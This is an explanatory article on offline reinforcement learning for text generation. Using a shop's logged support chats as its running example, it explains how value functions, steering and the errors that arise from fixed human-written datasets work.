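# Offline reinforcement learning for text generation: why fixed datasets of human text make value estimation hard

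## What does it mean to steer a text generator with learned values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past actions and their results. For text, the actions are words and the record is a body of writing with scores attached. Researchers use this record to train a value function, a model that predicts how well an unfinished piece of text will turn out. They can then use the value function to steer a language model towards continuations with higher predicted scores.

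Suppose an online shop has kept several years of support chats between customers and staff, and each chat has a reward of 1 if the staff solved the customer's problem and 0 if they did not. The shop could train a language model to imitate its staff, but the model would reproduce their good and bad habits in roughly the proportions found in the logs. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Sergey Levine describes such a model as a predictor of the keys people press on a keyboard. Its training favours solving the problem only where people happened to type solutions more often than mistakes.

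Levine gives an example similar to the shop's. One support expert is friendly but weak on technical matters, and another is technically strong but less friendly. Copying only their successful chats would give a program that is friendly with angry customers and technical with hard faults. A value function could in principle do better. The friendly expert's failed chats still show that a kind question calms an angry customer, and other chats show that calm customers stay patient through a long repair. A program that combines these lessons could calm the customer and then work through the repair, even if no single expert did both.

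### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Han and Hu (2026) describe the usual formal setup in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the prefix gives the next state, and a special end token closes the text. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the score of the whole text.

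A policy is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability at each prefix, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for token $a$ and prefix $s$. A language model assigns these probabilities, so it is already a policy, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of how developers refine models after their initial training. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities.

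A chat adds a complication, because the shop chooses only its own messages. Each customer reply also becomes part of the prefix. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, treat the customer as part of the environment, whose unknown behaviour has to be reflected in the data. They also treat an entire reply as one action when they plan across a conversation, since a single reward at the end may otherwise have to be attributed to thousands of token choices. Rewards can also come during the conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, kept the token as the action, with a vocabulary of 20,000, and computed a reward from each reply the human typed.

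The prefix also leaves out information about the customer, since two customers can type the same words but be in different moods and have different routers. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the problem as partially observed and computes values from the full history of tokens. The value at a prefix is then an average over all the customers who might have typed it.

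### Returns, values and advantages

The return is the total reward from a point in the text to the end of the episode, here the end of the chat. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ and one reward at the end, the return from any point in a shop chat is 1 if the staff eventually solved the problem and 0 otherwise.

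Three quantities follow. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from prefix $s$ when policy $\pi$ writes the rest. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes everything after it. The advantage is the difference:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a customer writes that a new router will not connect. The staff start their reply with "Have" (as in "Have you tried restarting it?") 60% of the time and with "Which" (as in "Which lights are on?") 40% of the time. They solve 50% of the chats that continue with "Have" and 80% of those that continue with "Which". The value of the prefix is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. "Have" has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.62 = −0.12, and "Which" has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.62 = 0.18. The advantages always sum to zero when weighted by how often the staff use each word.

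That sum is half of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a prefix to the values of the prefixes one step later. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give both halves:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next prefix. In the middle of a message, no reward arrives and the next prefix is certain, so with $\gamma = 1$ the Q of a token equals the V of the prefix with that token appended. After the last token of a message, the expectation is over the customer's possible replies.

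The superscript $\pi$ matters, because a prefix has no value apart from the writer who will finish the chat. A promising opening is worth little if the staff usually bungle what follows. Some methods therefore aim at $Q^*$, the expected return if the best possible policy took over, which replaces the average over next tokens with a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

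### The writers of the logs and the model that imitates them

A dataset's behaviour policy is the process that wrote it. For the shop, this is the staff, treated as one very uneven writer. Nobody can look up the policy's probabilities, because the logs record only what the staff typed, not how likely they were to type something else.

The shop can only approximate those probabilities, by training a language model on the logs to predict each next token. This model is the base generator. Snell and colleagues trained theirs from GPT-2 small, a language model that was small even by 2022 standards, and used the same symbol for it and for the writers it imitates. But the base generator differs from the writers because it gives a little probability to tokens that no staff member would type at that point. Snell and colleagues warned that a value function may estimate the values of these tokens wrongly.

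### Two ways to learn values

Outcome regression, also known as Monte Carlo estimation, trains the value function directly on the returns in the data. Every prefix of a solved chat gets the target 1, and every prefix of an unsolved chat gets the target 0. Training then reduces the squared error between prediction and target, summed over the prefixes:

$$\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the chat's final reward. The prediction with the lowest error is the average return at each prefix, which is the value under whoever wrote the logs. A long prefix seldom occurs twice, so in practice a neural network has to pool evidence from prefixes that resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues fit their Q-function in this way and point out that the job is ordinary supervised learning, with the same tools that developers already use to train models that score responses.

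Bootstrapping uses the Bellman equation as a training target. Each update moves the estimate at one prefix towards the immediate reward plus the model's own estimate for the next prefix, $r + \gamma V(s')$. At first, only the target for the final step of each chat reflects a real outcome. Once the model has learned values near the end, they inform the targets for earlier prefixes, and repeated passes spread information about the outcome back towards the opening message. Q-learning, the best-known method of this family, uses the maximum value over possible next tokens in its target and so aims at $Q^*$. Implementations usually compute the target with a second, slowly updated copy of the network, so that it does not shift with every training step.

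### The steering rule

With values in hand, one can change what the base generator writes without retraining it. Snell and colleagues used this rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Steering a text generator with learned values means multiplying each token's base probability at every prefix by the exponential of $\beta$ times the token's advantage, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The base generator is unchanged when $\beta$ is zero, and the highest-valued token gets nearly all of the probability as $\beta$ grows.

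Take two tokens with base probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, where the values are correct, the first token has advantage 0, the second has advantage 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The first weight is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The second is 0.4 × 2.718 ≈ 1.09. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.36 and 0.64, so the better token has overtaken the more common one. (If V is the exact average over these two tokens, the advantages are −0.4 and 0.6. The answer is the same, because V scales both weights equally and only the gap between the tokens counts.)

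The largest gap the shop's rewards allow is 1, when one token always leads to a solution and the other never does. In the router chat the gap is 0.3, and $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of "Which" only from 0.40 to 0.47. With $\beta = 5$, the probability rises to about 0.75. If the staff then finished the chat in their usual way, the chance of a solution would go from 62% to about 72%.

A steered generator keeps writing and steering until the chat ends, rather than letting the staff finish it. Jiang and colleagues restate for conversations a classical result that covers this case. If a new policy picks actions with at least as high an expected Q as the old policy's at every state, where Q assumes that the old policy finishes, then the new policy does at least as well overall. So steering at every token could not make the shop worse off if the base generator matched the staff exactly and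 the values were correct, though both are strong assumptions.

The exponential form is justified because it maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the steered probabilities move away from the base generator's. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts from that solution but scores only the few tokens that the base generator ranks highest, because scoring the entire vocabulary at every step takes a lot of computation.

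### Learning from a fixed record

In online reinforcement learning, the policy being trained repeatedly generates text, receives rewards for it, and updates. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it in their tutorial, the learner trains on a dataset collected once, from a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and meets real users only after training ends. These terms are easily confused with on-policy and off-policy. Learning is on-policy if the current model wrote the training text, and off-policy otherwise. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "off-policy" for text that earlier versions of the same model wrote during training. Training that reuses such text while still collecting more is off-policy but not offline.

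Companies often work between offline and online training. Jiang and colleagues describe "batch online" practice, in which a firm deploys a model for days or weeks, retrains it on the resulting conversations, and deploys it again. The shop is at an earlier stage, with logs that its staff wrote and no deployed model.

The most obvious reason to accept the restriction is that training through live conversation is burdensome. Levine and colleagues note that a dialogue program produces mostly nonsense early in training, and real people would have to sit through it. Simulated customers are the natural substitute, but Jiang and colleagues report that faithful ones are hard to build. The shop already has logs it can train on.

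Live learning also risks letting users teach the program something ugly. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, cite the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it turned pro-Hitler within a day. A fixed dataset lets developers clean the text and test the trained program before anyone talks to it. Jaques, Shen and colleagues started with 46,061 pairs of human input and chatbot reply, and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid entries.

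The third advantage is that one corpus can serve many goals. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues computed several rewards from a single batch of existing conversations, including the sentiment of the human's reply, the number of words typed and the number of times the person wrote "ha". They then trained a separate chatbot on each reward. The one trained on sentiment received the highest total rating from human judges, 15.4 against 13.0 for the one trained on explicit up and down votes, though the margins of error overlap. The shop could relabel its chats in the same way to reward short conversations or fewer refunds, if its logs contain the data needed to compute the new reward.

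### From 2019 to the present

Offline methods were applied to dialogue well before large language models existed. The tutorial by Levine and colleagues lists work on flight booking from 2008 and on restaurant information from 2011. Most systems of that period chose among a limited number of task-specific actions. The 2019 study applied offline methods to open conversation, generating replies token by token, and used 14,232 pairs of human input and chatbot reply. The study called this human interaction data, but more than 40 chatbots wrote the replies, which were the choices the method had to value. In 2022, Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning, which trains values by bootstrapping and applies the steering rule above.

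Offline work continues, using text from both people and language models. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) trains on logs of conversations led by human experts, which is close to the shop's case. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses dialogues simulated by a language model. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on negotiations in which language models played both parties.

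In most reinforcement learning of language models, the model instead writes fresh answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the update raises the probability of the better ones. Many of these methods have no value function. GRPO, a common one, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so every token in an answer gets the same credit. Han and Hu explain that methods do this because token-level advantages require a value function over prefixes, which often makes them hard to estimate. They add that even fresh samples are usually slightly off-policy, because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, and the samples may come from a version of the model a few updates old.

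Learned values may be coming back into use. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, trained value functions by outcome regression on mathematics solutions that a small language model had written, then used them to improve that model with 1,024 further samples. The untrained model solved 9.5% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Training that relied entirely on an ordinary value function to assign credit reached 11.5%, while GRPO reached 19.0%. Training with a value function that also took other attempts at the same problem and their scores as input reached 29.3%. Those scored attempts are easy to supply during training, when the model can attempt one problem 32 times, but a shop steering a live chat has no scored alternative versions of the same conversation.

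## Why do learned values go wrong on text the dataset does not contain?

A value function is trained only on text in its dataset. If the shop's staff always typed "Have" or "Which" after a given prefix, the logs contain the outcomes of those chats but no outcomes for the thousands of other tokens that could have come next. The network still outputs a value for every one of those tokens. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the unrealistic values that result "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

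Wrong values do harm because Q-learning builds them into its training targets and steering uses them to choose tokens. A badly chosen token then leads to prefixes that look even less like the dataset, where the values are even less reliable. A method can keep wrong values out of its training targets and still choose bad tokens when steering, which then lead it to these prefixes.

### How one wrong value spreads

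The trouble starts because Q-learning's target takes the maximum over every possible next token, including those nobody tried. Suppose at some late point in the router chats, the staff always continue with "Restart" and solve 60% of those chats. The network has learned the correct value, 0.6, for "Restart". For "Invoice", which nobody typed at that point, it outputs 0.9, perhaps because "Invoice" appeared in many billing chats that ended well.

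The highest value at this prefix is now 0.9, so the token just before it gets a target of 0.9 instead of 0.6. The staff typed that earlier token in thousands of chats and solved only 60% of them, but the target does not depend on those outcomes. Each further round of training moves the 0.9 back another token, until it reaches the customer's opening message. More chats of the same kind would not help, because they would all get the same inflated target.

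The problem also occurs without neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Q-learning with a table that has one entry for each state and action. An entry for an untried action is never updated, so it keeps its random starting value, which may still be the maximum. A neural network replaces that random value with a prediction based on similar text. The prediction is usually better, but the dataset contains nothing to check it against.

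Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote down how the errors accumulate:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the gap between the estimate after $k$ rounds of training and the true optimal value, and $\delta_k$ is the new error from fitting the target in that round. So the total error at a token is at most the new error plus the worst error one step later, multiplied by the discount factor. Kumar and colleagues expect $\delta_k$ to be large outside the data, because training never directly reduces it there. Even small errors can matter in long texts. With $\gamma = 1$ and a new error of 0.01 at each token, the bound for a 200-token chat reaches 2, which is twice the shop's maximum reward. (This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel.)

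A program that learns online can correct its overestimates. If a live chatbot overrates "Invoice", it will type it, confuse the customer and receive a reward of 0, and the estimate will fall. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the program to try things it knows little about. An offline program gets no such correction. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe errors building up through bootstrapping, with no new experience to correct them.

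Value estimates can also be inaccurate for text that does appear in the logs. Fujimoto and colleagues note that training minimizes the average error over the dataset, so common situations count for more than rare ones. A phrase that the staff typed twice in five years has little influence on the network, even though a steered generator might use it every day. Fujimoto and colleagues also note that a finite dataset misrepresents the probabilities of what follows an action. This doesn't matter within a message, because typing a token always produces the same next prefix, but it matters when the customer replies. If only two customers answered a question and both were patient, the logs make the question look safer than it is.

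### The largest of 20,000 errors

Q-learning can overestimate values even when the network's estimates are correct on average, because it uses the highest estimate. If all 20,000 tokens in a vocabulary have the same true value at some prefix, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero, the highest estimate will be about 4 standard deviations too high on average. With 100 possible actions, the figure would be about 2.5, and with 10 it would be about 1.5.

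Suppose every token actually leads to a solution 60% of the time, and the errors in the value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be around 1.0, which would mean the problem is certain to be solved.

The errors in this illustration are independent, but many real errors are correlated because the network computes all its values at a prefix from the same internal summary of the text. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the average excess would fall from 4 standard deviations to 2. True values also differ, and most tokens would be nonsense at any given point, so an error has to be large enough to make nonsense look better than a sensible reply. But errors are probably larger for tokens that the staff never typed, which makes those tokens more likely to have the highest estimated value.

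*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions Double Q-learning, a standard remedy that maintains two separate value estimators. One can choose the action it estimates to be best while the other supplies that action's value, so an overestimate in one does not automatically enter the target. This reduces the bias from taking a maximum but does not supply the missing data.

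### The original experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using only movement data generated by computer programs. The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to value actions and another to choose actions that the first values highly. The researchers used one DDPG agent's recorded experience to train a second agent, which could not collect any of its own.

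The experiments used three kinds of dataset. The first covered a full training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to the movements for variety. The second held a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task. In the third, two agents trained side by side on the same growing dataset, but only one controlled the robot.

The second agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data in all three tests. The side-by-side result is the most striking, because the gap was large in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The values of the agent in control stayed stable, while the second agent's values diverged. The agent in control had one advantage: its own mistakes showed up in the data. With expert data, the second agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because it valued them far too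 highly.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. After training on data from an expert, the robot earned negative returns, even though the algorithm's value estimates were enormous and positive. Larger datasets did not fix the problem, which suggests that it was not ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes a small dataset.

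Kumar and colleagues also used a small grid to show where the errors come from. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the program that produced the data usually went to the bottom-right. Standard Q-learning developed large errors for moves that were rare in the data, and these errors spread to squares that the data covered well. When the researchers instead estimated only the value of the original program's behaviour, the errors spread much less. But those values were of limited use for finding the goal, because that program usually went to the wrong corner.

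Data from random behaviour did less harm than data from experts. Kumar and colleagues found that a standard algorithm often did well on random data. They attribute this to every action being equally likely, so that none falls outside the data. Expert data contain no mistakes, so they give no evidence that mistakes reduce reward. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise found that DDPG could learn two simple tasks from only 5,000 random steps. Random data would not work for text generation, because random typing covers very few of the possible strings. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows 400 million two-token strings and 8 trillion three-token strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

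Results from Atari video games suggest that the problem also arises when actions come from a fixed list, as tokens do, and not only when they vary continuously, as robot movements do. In these games, the player picks from a short list of joystick actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the algorithms of the time on data from one game-playing program. The algorithms did worse than both that program and a standard algorithm that learned online. Jaques and colleagues ran into similar trouble with chatbots in their 2019 dialogue study.

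Learning values from a fixed dataset can still succeed. Levine and colleagues describe a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged robot attempts, although further practice on real robots improved it considerably. The outcome still depends heavily on the data. *RankQ* (2026) warns that plain bootstrapping on a fixed dataset with poor coverage can lead to overestimation, which can make training collapse.

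### Errors that remain when the targets are right

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether bootstrapping causes the problem and whether better training targets would solve it. They repeated the side-by-side experiment on 57 Atari games, with an active agent that played and a passive agent that learned from the same data. Although both agents used a form of Double Q-learning, the passive agent generally failed to learn the games properly.

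The two agents gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps of training, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, some of the passive agent's values were strongly inflated and kept growing.

To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. Both networks then received the same sequence of targets, which was good enough for the active agent to learn from. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent's scores improved only a little, and it learned effectively only in the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. They attribute the problem mostly to neural networks extrapolating badly from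 a fixed set of data.

A harsher test used two copies of a partly trained agent. One copy stayed frozen and generated data, while the other continued training on that data. Although both started with the same network, the second copy's scores fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in which the training targets are perfect but the behaviour is still wrong. The agent earns 1 for taking action A in the first state and nothing for anything else. The dataset contains only the best behaviour, which is to take A in the first state to reach the second, then B to return. The algorithm estimates an action's value by averaging over similar states where the data include that action. Each action appears only once in the data, so it gets the same value in both states.

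With a discount factor of 0.9, A has a value of about 5.3 and B about 4.7. Both values are exactly right for the situations in the data, and no training target used an untried action. But the agent values A above B in every state, so it also takes A in the second state, where A earns nothing. Similarly, if "Goodbye" appears at the end of many of the shop's solved chats and never at the start of one, a network could give it a high value as the answer to a customer's first message.

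### Steering towards a rare token

Snell and colleagues encountered this problem in text generation. They trained values on human-written text, including Reddit comments, with targets that use only tokens from the dataset. Steering with these values could still work poorly because the base generator leaves very unlikely tokens available.

Language models give every token some probability because the network takes the exponential of each token's score and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Training also discourages probabilities close to zero, since the penalty for each token in the data is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model therefore does better if it leaves a little probability for tokens it does not expect. These small probabilities add up. If 19,000 tokens each have a one-in-a-million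 chance, the generator will pick one of them about 2% of the time.

Without steering, such a token is an occasional oddity. Steering can make it the most likely choice. Suppose the base generator gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The second is slightly better than the first, with an estimated advantage of 0.5 against 0. The third is a bad choice that nobody on the staff ever typed at this point, but the value function mistakenly gives it an advantage of 3. The steering rule then gives these probabilities:

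| Token | Estimated advantage | No steering | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 70% | 51% | 13% | 0.04% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 | 29% | 35% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Rare, wrongly valued | 3 | 1% | 15% | 73% | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 4$, the generator picks the bad token almost every time. If the estimate for that token had been −0.5, the generator would have picked the token that really is slightly better about 75% of the time at the same $\beta$. A large $\beta$ makes the generator follow accurate value estimates more closely, but it also increases the harm from a single wrong one.

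The low base probability gives only limited protection, because the rule multiplies it by an exponential of the advantage. If a token becomes ten times rarer, an extra advantage of about $2.3/\beta$ cancels the difference, which is less than 0.6 at $\beta = 4$.

If a shop's rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true advantage can exceed 1, so the shop can easily fix part of the problem by limiting its value estimates to the same range. The bad token's share is then at most 16% at $\beta = 4$, but it could still reach 83% at $\beta = 10$. Snell and colleagues suggest either removing the least likely tokens before steering or pushing down the values of unseen tokens during training. They preferred the second method because it needed less tuning when the model was generating text.

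### Drifting away from the logs

After the generator produces an odd token, it has to continue from there. A chat about a router that suddenly mentions an invoice may resemble nothing in the logs, so every later value estimate is an extrapolation, and so are the base generator's probabilities. The chance of such an error grows with the length of the reply. If the generator has a 15% chance of a bad choice at each token, about 96% of 20-token replies will contain at least one. At the unsteered generator's rate of 1%, about 18% would.

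A strict ban on rare tokens would not prevent drift, because common tokens can combine in uncommon ways. Suppose steering always selects a word that the staff use 30% of the time at that point. Each choice is normal, but after ten in a row, the result is text that the staff would write about six times in a million.

*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) observed this kind of drift in simulated robots. The robots had been trained with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data. Even so, when they began to act, their states and actions differed clearly from those in the training data, and the learned values can be very inaccurate in such regions. According to the paper, the shift can be especially severe when the new agent is much better than the one that produced the data. For example, a robot that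 has learned to run from records of random movement will spend its time in situations that random movement seldom reaches. Steering is meant to do better than the staff, so some drift is to be expected when it works.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They took agents trained offline on six simulated control tasks, let them keep learning through live practice, and compared their actions with an expert's throughout. In many of the tasks, the agents improved only in situations they reached themselves, not in those from the original dataset. Their accuracy in the situations they reached was also the best predictor of their overall performance. This suggests that the agents had already learned most of what the data could teach them, and that their main weakness was in situations the data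 did not cover. However, the study measured errors in the agents' actions, not in their learned values.

They also report a result that favours steering. At each step, they nudged the robot's chosen action slightly in the direction that would most raise its estimated value, without changing the value function. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks they tested, often by a lot, so values learned offline can still be a useful guide when the program is running. But a robot can turn a joint a fraction of a degree further and stay close to the movements in its training data. A text generator can't make a change that small, because it must output one whole token or another, and the rest of the reply has to follow from that token.

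## What does a corpus of human text leave out?

Much of the evidence on offline learning comes from games and simulated robots, where similar situations recur, a program chooses the actions and can record their probabilities, and the simulator supplies the score. The shop's chats have none of these properties, and collecting more chats would fill only some of the gaps.

### A tree whose branches never rejoin

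Token histories form a tree whose branches never rejoin, because each prefix contains every earlier token. Two chats that differ in their second word have different prefixes from then on, even if every later word is the same. In chess, by contrast, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a walking robot returns to nearly the same posture with every stride.

The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. If writers chose among ten equally likely words at each step, a given six-word opening would appear about once in a million chats. Real writing is more repetitive, and stock greetings recur thousands of times, but almost every prefix that extends to the middle of a long chat occurs only once.

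This makes it hard to combine good parts of different conversations, which researchers call stitching. Levine hoped a program could learn to calm a customer from one expert's chats and to repair the fault from another's. In a maze, two such paths would cross at a junction, and the value learned there from one path would also update the other. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) shows that bootstrapping gains from such crossings because the error in its advantage estimates depends on how soon paths from two states meet, rather than on the full length of the task. In a tree, paths never meet again after they split, so with a table of values, bootstrapping and outcome regression would both give each prefix the average outcome of the chats that pass through it.

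In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that dialogue generation belongs to this class of problems. If so, simpler methods that imitate high-scoring text should do about as well as Q-learning. They studied only single replies that a language model wrote to fixed conversations.

Unlike a table, a neural network can stitch two chats together if it represents "calm customer, router still offline" the same way in both. Levine expects language models to have learned such concepts already, since a customer's mood helps predict what people type. But the network may also treat two prefixes as alike when only one of the customers has already restarted the router twice. Stitching text relies on the same generalization that produces extrapolation errors, and the logs contain no chat that follows the combined path against which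 to check the result.

### One ending for each conversation

A researcher can restart a game from a saved position and play it out a hundred times, but the shop has only one ending for each chat. Suppose a router starts working just after an employee suggests moving it off the floor. The advice may have worked, the provider may have repaired a fault in the street, or the customer may have been patient enough to wait. The reward is 1 in every case, and outcome regression assigns it to the whole chat, including the employee's earlier wrong guesses.

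Averaging over many chats would separate luck from good advice. By the usual statistical standards, telling a reply that solves 80% of problems from one that solves 50% takes about 40 chats with each, and telling 65% from 60% takes about 1,500 with each. A long prefix appears in only one chat, so the estimate depends on how well the network pools similar chats. A network large enough to memorize the logs can instead fit every outcome exactly, and it will then predict certain success throughout a chat that succeeded by luck.

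Taking a maximum over next tokens credits lucky outcomes to the choice of token, even if the maximum covers only tokens in the logs. Suppose ten chats share a prefix and then split, each with a 50% chance of success whatever the staff type next. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and tabular Q-learning would then give the shared prefix a value of 1 instead of 0.5.

A conversation contains more information than its final reward. *Grounded in Reality* uses 1,600 conversations between pharmacists and patients for training. For each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The model being trained then writes its own question, which earns full credit if it targets an item on the list and half credit if it is only relevant. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of precisely targeted questions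 rose from 13% to 41%.

This method avoids estimating long-run values, but it can't fully credit an excellent question that the pharmacist never thought to pursue. The model also learned the pharmacists' preference for short conversations, which typically lasted three to five turns.

### Probabilities nobody recorded

A program that plays a game can store the probability of each action it takes. A corpus of human text doesn't record how likely the writer was to choose each word, and we can't estimate that probability by counting which words follow a prefix that occurs only once.

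The base generator estimates how likely each word is, but its estimate combines people who write differently. Suppose three of five equally busy employees always type "Have" and the other two always type "Which". The generator learns probabilities of 60% and 40%, although no employee chose between the words at those odds. The two who type "Which" may also be better at repairs, which would explain some of their higher success rate. After typing "Which", the generator can continue like those two employees, but only to the extent that their skill shows in the text.

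A corpus of human text does not record how likely its writers were to produce a given text, so methods that try to keep a generator close to those writers can only keep it close to an estimate of them. Importance weights, which adjust logged results for the differences between a new policy and the writers, require dividing by these unknown probabilities.

### What the writers knew

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small puzzle to show what happens when a writer knows something that the text leaves out. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

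Every opened box in the records contains a prize, so the model correctly predicts that the expert will find one. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The model's mistake is to use the first of these formulas where it needs the second:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid c) = \sum_h P(h \mid c)\,P(\text{prize} \mid h, c), \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(c)) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{prize} \mid h, c)$$

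Here $c$ is the chosen box and $h$ is the hidden location of the prize. The expert's choice reveals $h$, so $P(h \mid c)$ is the right distribution to use when predicting the expert. The notation $\mathrm{do}(c)$ means that someone without the expert's knowledge made the choice, so the choice gives no information about $h$.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion, and it can grow over a conversation. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. In their simulation of a choice among five slot machines, a model that treated its past choices as an expert's tended to repeat them, often on the wrong machine. A model that treated its past choices as interventions tried more machines and found the best one.

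Their paper is mainly about imitation, but the same problem distorts value estimates. Suppose half of the shop's router chats come from an outage that is about to end and half from a loose cable. The staff can see outages on a status page that is missing from the logs. They type "Please wait" during an outage and "Check the cable" otherwise.

| Reply | Solved if outage | Solved if loose cable | Success rate in the logs | Success rate without the status page |
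|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please wait" | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| "Check the cable" | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

A value function trained on the chats assigns a higher value to "Please wait", even though that is the worse reply for a generator that has no access to the page. More chats would make the estimates more precise but still misleading. Averaging over all the customers who might have typed a given prefix gives the right value only if the staff had no relevant information beyond the text.

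Support staff often write from information that a model would lack. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) examined human replies about a referral programme that gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. A checking program built on a language model compared 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 replies with the documents and customer records available to an automated agent. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies left nothing unresolved. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The study did not measure the resulting error in learned values.

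The most direct remedy is to give the model that information. Once the prize's location is visible, both formulas above give the same answer. Stoianov and colleagues used the unresolved claims to extend the agent's documents and tools. They also trained the agent on its own fresh answers, giving it credit for covering a staff claim only if the checker could verify that claim. In a live test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for an older scripted bot. That comparison tests the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the verified claims.

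Other hidden causes were never recorded. Levine notes that much of the state of a conversation exists only in the two speakers' minds. The problem shrinks if their messages reveal most of what matters, as when a customer describes the router's lights in detail.

Ortega and colleagues also propose "counterfactual teaching". The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and training makes the expert's action more likely. The interaction then continues from the model's own action. The expert must be available during training and know the hidden facts. A trainer with only logs can't substitute another chat that begins with the model's chosen word, because that chat may have had a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from logs alone as an open problem, even if the dataset contains every possible interaction, and say progress requires assumptions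 about what the hidden causes might be.

Logs sometimes contain a usable experiment. If the shop once assigned opening scripts to chats at random, the choice of script could not depend on anything the staff knew about the customer, so comparing the scripts' success rates would be fair.

### The mistakes people do not make

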